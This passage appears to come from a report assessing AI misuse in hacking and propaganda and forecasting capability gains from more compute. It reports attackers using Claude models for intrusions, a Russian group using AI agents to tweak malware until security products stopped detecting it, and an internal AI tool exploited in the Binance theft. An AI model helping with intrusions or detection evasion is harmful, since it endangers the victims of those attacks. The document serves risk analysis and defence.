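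Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later cases, up to August 2026. One person got into at least 14 of 42 targets in a campaign against a political movement. A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. Some break-ins took two or three hours.

All of these attacks relied on techniques that predate AI, exploiting stolen passwords and outdated software, but they needed far fewer people. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no attack that used its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, so the attacks evidently didn't require the largest models available. They probably did require fairly recent ones, since the best models of 2024 could barely complete AISI's beginner exercises.

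A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to modify the malware until they stopped detecting it. Irregular had found GPT-6 Astra no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, but an attacker who can retry in private doesn't need a model that evades detection on the first try.

Greater autonomy doesn't necessarily mean greater harm, either. According to Anthropic, people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions.

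### Flaws that defenders found

Anthropic gave its partners early access to Mythos Preview so they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks.

Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these by late May. They found that 91% were real and 62% deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75.

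Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the project's progress after nearly five months. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed, though its dashboard listed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also questions the claim that over 90% of the findings are real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. That comparison is inconclusive because more than 2,000 reported findings had no outcome yet, and withdrawing a report may take less time than repairing a program.

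Models now find flaws much faster than people can check and fix them. A stronger model would add to the backlog of unfixed flaws unless it also helped fix them. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, while Mythos Preview found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mythos Preview doesn't account for all of this twelvefold increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better techniques for using them. Over those months, Mozilla built a system that let models run code to test suspected flaws, and spread the search across many machines. Opus 4.6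 also found an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws with this system. Mozilla doesn't say how long each model ran, so we can't tell from the two counts how many flaws each would find with equal effort.

XBOW, which sells automated security testing, made a more controlled comparison. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the test, which used web applications with known flaws and counted a success only if the model demonstrated a working exploit. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. With access to the source code, the reduction was 55%. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller.

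Mythos Preview was also expected to cost five times as much per token as an Opus model. When Ziegler compared models at equal estimated cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best, and giving a cheaper model more time was often better. XBOW had early access from Anthropic and sells a service that combines several models, so the company had commercial reasons both to praise Mythos Preview and to find that it was not enough by itself.

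Another security company, AISLE, argued that even very small models could do some of the same work. In its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models tested detected a flaw Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that AISLE had given the models very detailed context, including which part of the code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for.

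That help seems to matter a lot. AISLE reports that a small open model worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. For *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file and asked them to find the flaw. Each model made eight attempts, and none produced a completely correct answer.

Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, but XBOW found it better than Opus 4.6. A stronger model seems to help defenders search unfamiliar code, though an older one can find many of the same flaws if someone narrows the search or pays for more attempts.

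### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) summarises the exchange's own account. The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code after interviews for a job that didn't exist.

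On 20 October, the hackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' systems. Nine days later they began the withdrawals, which continued for nearly four hours. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* quotes Binance as listing "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods.

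Shortly after the theft, before Binance published its account, analysts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that the attackers had used AI. Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, later argued that Binance's internal AI tool was the new element. He said in UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* that the other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused passwords, didn't require a language model.

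The hackers may still have used AI to write messages or code without leaving evidence, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they needed a frontier model. The internal tool helped them because it gave access to other employees' systems, and a weaker model with the same access might have worked just as well. Attacks of this kind could become more common as companies give AI tools more access to their systems, even if the models stop improving.

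### Influence operations without much of an audience

Propagandists have also used AI mainly to save labour. Anthropic describes nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. One, which it traced to a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts promoted the articles, but most drew little visible response from real people. Another, aimed at Malaysia, managed about a thousand fake accounts and let its operators set how many artificial views each target should receive, so view counts from such a network are not evidence that anyone read the material.

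Anthropic rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on one platform) to six. It rated both of these operations Category Two. The operations that reached the most people already had broadcasters to distribute their material. One in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because a radio station broadcast its content every day.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) likewise describes operators who combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts. A larger model might write better articles, but it wouldn't supply a radio station or persuade people to visit an unknown website.

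Anthropic may underestimate what these operations could have achieved, because it stopped several before they could build an audience. It also can't see what happens to the material after it leaves Claude, and the Breakout Scale measures how far content spreads but not whether anyone believes it.

Election advertising is different because campaigns can buy an audience. Campaigns used AI-made advertisements heavily in the November 2026 US midterms, but spending and the number of advertisements don't measure the effect on voters. That would require a randomised trial, and attributing the effect to AI would also require a comparison with similar advertisements made without it.

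Chatbots might influence people in everyday conversations, outside any political campaign. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which users sought information or advice. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot replies, compared with 63% of popular Reddit comments on the same topics. But the most common technique was "logical appeal", a broad category that includes much ordinary explanation. Because the users were simulated, the study couldn't measure whether the replies would change anyone's mind.

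### Why incidents are weak evidence about scale

Victims often keep intrusions secret, and the public cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable or new, and it sees only what people do with Claude. The UK AI Security Institute points out that anyone can run an open-weight model on private systems where no developer can monitor it. Even after reconstructing an attack, investigators may not know which model the attacker used, let alone how much compute went into training it.

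Developers also restrict access to their strongest models. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. The lack of known attacks with Mythos-class models could mean that the restrictions and safeguards worked, that attackers didn't need such models, or that attackers used them undetected. It doesn't show that the models would be of little use to an attacker.

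Real influence operations are hard to compare with the persuasion trials, mainly because the largest effects in the trials came from political conversations with a chatbot, which people rarely choose to have, while most known operations published articles and posts. The operations' small audiences therefore don't contradict the large effects in the trials. They also can't show whether a newer model would persuade a larger share of the people who join a conversation.

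### One intrusion or many votes

An attacker who tries many targets may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of targets. With 30 targets and a 1% chance at each, the attacker has a 26% chance of getting into at least one. If a better model raises the chance at each target to 2%, the overall chance rises to 45%. Real targets often share software and defences, so attempts aren't fully independent, but even a modest gain in reliability can matter when one break-in exposes the data of hundreds of companies.

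Changing an election result usually requires changing many votes. If one in a hundred people changed their vote after talking with a chatbot, a campaign would need a million conversations to change 10,000 votes. With a model twice as persuasive, it would still need half a million, and some of the people persuaded might change their minds again before election day.

But persuading one well-placed person can do as much harm as a technical attack. The Binance hackers needed to convince one engineer that a job was real. Persuasion trials about the minimum wage or the monarchy don't measure that kind of deception. OpenAI's game in which a model plays a con artist comes closer, but the victim is another language model.

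## Forecasts for the next tenfold step

Most forecasts of AI hacking skill made since late 2024 were too low. Hardly anyone has made a forecast about AI persuasion that could be checked against later events.

### AISI's expectations for 2026

By May 2026, two new models had beaten both of AISI's trends for the cyber time horizon, a doubling every 8 months and a later estimate of every 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes when Anthropic released it in September 2025. By a rough calculation, the slower trend would have taken the best models to about 29 minutes by April 2026, and the faster one to about 45. Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI began testing that month, solved every task of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI presents its curve as an imperfect summary of past results, not a prediction.

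According to Engadget, AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, both solved it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

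This is a slightly unfair test of the forecast, because AISI predicted how long the network would last as designed, and the fault in the router made it easier to attack. Still, AISI doesn't treat the result as an accident. The Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* that AISI thinks cyber skills advanced faster in 2026 than AISI had forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year.

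AISI also sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a weaker claim than a forecast of further acceleration. AISI has tested only a handful of models on a few networks since April, and so little evidence could hardly show a slowdown this soon.

### A forecast for Cybench

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published a more formal forecast, for the hacking exercises in Cybench. They used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The ratings work like those of chess players. The forecast had two steps:

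rating = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The forecast used a straight line fitted to the models that led the field when they came out, and the S-curve σ fitted to every model with a Cybench score. The scores came from running 17 models with simple software and at most 2 million tokens per attempt. A second version added the best results that other groups had published.

The researchers had tried several forecasting methods on older tests. Predicting a model's rating from its release date, and then its score from that rating, gave a typical error of 9.5 points, while starting from training compute gave 19.7. They suggest that release date works well because it reflects both larger training runs and better algorithms.

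The forecast for January 2026 was a Cybench score of 55% with simple software and 66% with the best available. The best published score at the end of 2025 was 82%. The central estimate for reaching 90% was December 2026, so the forecast curve would have passed 82% around July, and models reached that score about six months early. In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic runs. The 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from that month to April 2029.

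Pimpale and colleagues' data came almost entirely from models that had improved through pre-training, and they had warned that reasoning models might bring faster progress. Their forecasts weren't always too low, however. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, their method predicted 87% with the best software, but the actual result was 80.9%.

### What forecasters expected

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was close to the actual result for machine-learning research problems and for hard mathematics. It was furthest off for Cybench, where the best score at the time of the survey was 35%. The median forecast was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. The forecast implied that the odds of success would roughly triple, but they rose more than eightfold.

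Some of the written explanations suggest that forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend. Other forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny. That second mistake concerns what companies disclose, so the miss somewhat exaggerates how badly the forecasters misjudged the technology. On the other hand, the group expected too little even though it was unusually optimistic about AI progress, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

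The survey also included the closest thing to a public forecast on persuasion. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion risk rating from medium to high during 2025, but OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the question was never resolved. The median for a similar question about cybersecurity was 60%, and OpenAI did raise that rating. Even if the persuasion question had been resolved, it would have revealed little about how many points a newer model adds, because each rating covers a wide range of ability.

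Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts on many subjects with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. None of these forecasts concerns persuasion, and the closest to hacking is about METR's software tasks. On those tasks, most forecasters expected an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April.

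Todd's early forecasts were also too low. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new trend. Todd had also underestimated how quickly scores can climb from a low level. On a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% corresponds to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. After Todd corrected both mistakes, the forecasts became more accurate.

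Most of these misses probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence that forecasts run too low than the same number of independent misses would be. Forecasters in late 2024 and early 2025 had seen little of what reasoning models could do, and anyone who underestimated them would have been wrong about hacking, software and mathematics together. A forecast made now can start from the faster trend, so it doesn't need a further upward correction just because the older ones were too low.

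### Persuasion after ten times the compute

In the 2026 trials against expert humans, AI persuaders moved people by 12.9 points on average. The table adds the gains per tenfold step that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from their 2025 conversations.

| Models used to estimate the gain | Gain (points) | Forecast effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 14.7 | 14.3 to 15.2 |
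| All models | 1.59 | 14.5 | 14.0 to 15.0 |
| Models with their developers' post-training | 0.32 | 13.2 | 11.7 to 14.8 |

The ranges account for uncertainty in the gain but not in the 12.9 points. All three include values from 14.3 to 14.8, but the last also includes the possibility of a less persuasive model.

The middle row is the best single forecast if the next model follows the average pattern, but it combines two sets of numbers that don't quite match. The 2026 policy trials used only the facts-and-evidence prompt, and scale may add more than the 1.59-point average with that prompt. The middle row would also be slightly low if persuasion grows by a fixed percentage. The gain Hackenburg and colleagues measured was 15% of the effect they started from, and 15% of 12.9 is 1.9 points.

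If the extra 1.6 points fade as fast as the rest of the effect did in the 2026 trials, only about 0.2 points would be left after five to ten months.

The table covers only what the extra compute is likely to add, so the model that a developer releases after a tenfold step could fall well outside it. One update to GPT-4o in 2025 added 3.5 points with no known increase in scale, and a developer has time for several such updates in 17 months.

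### Hacking after ten times the compute

Nobody has measured how much a tenfold step adds to hacking skill, so a forecast has to go by way of the calendar. With compute growing fivefold a year, a tenfold step takes 17.2 months. Over that period,

growth in time horizon = 2^(17.2 / doubling time in months)

A doubling time of 8 months makes the horizon about 4.4 times as long, and a doubling time of 4.7 months makes it about 12.6 times as long. Across Epoch AI's range for compute growth, fourfold to sixfold a year, the first multiple would be between 3.8 and 5.6 and the second between 10 and 19.

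AISI put the 80% horizon of frontier models at about 2 hours in mid-2026, with 2.5 million tokens per task. These trends would take it to 9 or 25 hours by late 2027. 25 hours is about twice as long as the longest task in the set AISI described in May.

Suppose a model completes a task half the time, and each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success. The success rate on that same task would rise to 82% if the model's horizon grew 4.4 times, and to 93% if it grew 12.6 times.

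Both figures reflect better algorithms, post-training and tools as well as scale. Todd names four drivers of progress: pre-training, reinforcement learning, more compute at run time, and better software around the model. AISI's fixed token budget and simple software hold the last two roughly constant, so its trend leaves out some of the progress available to an attacker. The trend still combines the effects of pre-training and reinforcement learning, and of larger training runs and better methods.

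The hacking forecast therefore isn't comparable with the persuasion table. A persuasion trend based on dates would include changes like the GPT-4o update. If the hacking estimate were based on identically trained models, it would exclude most of what produced the 12.6 figure.

Many attackers will also get these skills later than the trends suggest, because they can only use the best closed models with safeguards in place. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects the abilities seen on Zero Energy to reach open-weight models during 2027. If open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, as AISI estimates, they would reach them between January and April of that year, counting from GPT-6 Astra's release.

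### How much of the growth comes from compute

Improvements in time horizon multiply, so it makes sense to divide them on a logarithmic scale. If compute accounts for a share s of the logarithm of the growth, then

growth from compute = (total growth)^s

If compute's share is one half, compute would supply a factor of about 3.5 of a 12.6-fold increase, and everything else would supply another 3.5. With the slower trend, compute would supply a factor of 2.1. The one-half share is an assumption that seems reasonable given published estimates of general progress, though those estimates vary widely.

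By one estimate, training compute accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimate combines Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth in training compute with Sevilla's figure of a threefold annual saving from better algorithms. It leaves out newer post-training methods, which Epoch AI credits with about the same benefit as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If developers gained that benefit over two years, compute's share would fall to 42%.

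Anthropic's capability index allows a separate estimate of how much of the company's trend comes from compute. Mythos Preview scored above that trend. If its size explains the whole lead, compute accounts for about 30% of the trend assuming the model used ten times the compute of an Opus model, and about 50% assuming it used four times.

| Share credited to compute | Growth in horizon, 8-month doubling | Growth in horizon, 4.7-month doubling |
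|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 42% | 1.9 times | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |
| 59% | 2.4 times | 4.5 times |
| 100% | 4.4 times | 12.6 times |

In tests by AISI and Lyptus, using ten times as many tokens at run time lengthened the horizon by a factor of 4.0 to 5.7. For shares between 30 and 59%, ten times the training compute would usually lengthen it by less.

All these shares come from general measures, and the share for hacking may differ. GPT-4.5 received a low cyber rating despite its much larger pre-training run, which suggests that the share for hacking is below 30%, at least for a model without training in long reasoning.

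A more basic objection is that the contributions of scale and post-training may not be separable, because larger models may gain more from reinforcement learning. Suppose that, compared with a small model with old post-training, a tenfold larger model with old post-training has twice the horizon, a small model with new post-training also has twice the horizon, and a large model with new post-training has twelve times the horizon. The two separate effects multiply to a fourfold increase, and the remaining factor of three comes from combining the changes. On a log scale, scale accounts for 28% of the growth if we count it first (a factor of two) and 72% if we count it second (a factor of six). Both figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of scale with old post-training and the second measures its effect with new post-training.

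The persuasion results suggest the opposite interaction, since good post-training brought a mid-sized model close to the largest ones. Post-training may therefore partly replace scale in a short conversation but make scale more valuable in a long attack. If so, using a single estimate of scale's share of the gains for both abilities would overstate it for persuasion and understate it for hacking.

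The calculation above assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note strong disagreement among researchers about whether this factor grows, and say that the choice can vastly change predictions. Partly for this reason, they now prefer to forecast from how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If the factor does grow, the calculation would understate the gain from the next tenfold step, even with a correct estimate of compute's past share.

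### The largest sources of error

The forecast depends most on how much of the trend is due to compute, which is unknown. Crediting compute with the whole 4.7-month trend gives a 12.6-fold gain, six times the gain from crediting it with 30%. Errors in this share usually overstate the effect of scale, but if compute interacts strongly with other factors, even a 50% share could be too low. For persuasion, the equivalent estimates are gains of 1.83 and 0.32 points.

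Saturated tests mostly make hacking forecasts too low. AISI's low token budget also hides some of the progress. A budget of 50 million tokens implies a doubling time of about 2.9 months, at which the horizon would grow about sixtyfold in 17 months. That figure mainly shows how unreliable the extrapolation becomes far past the longest tasks. Undetected cheating makes the forecasts too high.

Persuasion tests leave more room for higher scores. But the forecast gain of 1.6 points is too high if models already present nearly as many facts as people can take in during a short conversation.

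The trend could break in either direction, though recent breaks have all been upward. The choice between a doubling time of 8 months and one of 4.7 months alone changes the hacking forecast by a factor of nearly three. Automated AI research could cause another break. In a November 2026 letter to the British prime minister, described by the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders warned that such automation could substantially speed up progress as early as 2027. In August, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from under 1% in February. AISI's leaders call their conclusion a conjecture, and much of the evidence comes from the developers' own estimates.

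Limits on post-training compute are also a reason to expect slower progress. Post-training used to take so little compute that developers could increase it quickly without making the whole run much more expensive. Once it takes about as much compute as pre-training, it can grow only about as fast as the total. If the rapid growth in post-training produced much of the acceleration since 2024, a forecast based on 4.7 months will be too high, unless better methods make up the difference.

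Limits on data and hardware would mostly lower or delay both forecasts. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens of text, and one of 10²⁸ needs about 183 trillion. A developer without that much good text would have to repeat some of what it had or generate more with models, and the extra compute might then add less than it did in the past. AISI's letter lists shortages of both data and computing power among the things that could slow progress.

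Slower growth in compute has a less obvious effect. If it fell from fivefold to threefold a year, a tenfold step would take 25 months instead of 17. In the example with equal shares, compute would still lengthen the horizon 3.5 times, but the other improvements would have eight more months and could contribute a factor of 6.4. The next tenfold larger model would then come later and be about 23 times better than its predecessor, instead of 12.6 times. Someone comparing only the two models might conclude that scaling had become *more* effective. (This assumes that the other improvements keep their pace, which is doubtful, because researchers also need compute for their experiments.)

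Undisclosed compute probably distorts the size of the forecasts least, but it makes them hard to check. Errors in outsiders' compute estimates may have made the 0.32 points for developers' own models too low. In a comparison of two hacking models, such an error could make the estimated gain from a tenfold step too high or too low. For example, if GPT-6 Astra used three times the compute of GPT-5.6 Sol and an analyst assumed ten times, the analyst would attribute the gain to a full tenfold step when it came from about half of one on a log scale.

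Better disclosure might help with this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI has shared the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to follow progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the prediction error, and it corresponds roughly to the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A base model has had no post-training, so its perplexity would reflect pre-training alone. Under the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a tenfold step would cut an error of 2.0 to 1.78, which would reduce perplexity from 7.4 to 5.9. Better data or algorithms could produce the same drop with less compute. To make their figures comparable, companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text and in compatible units.
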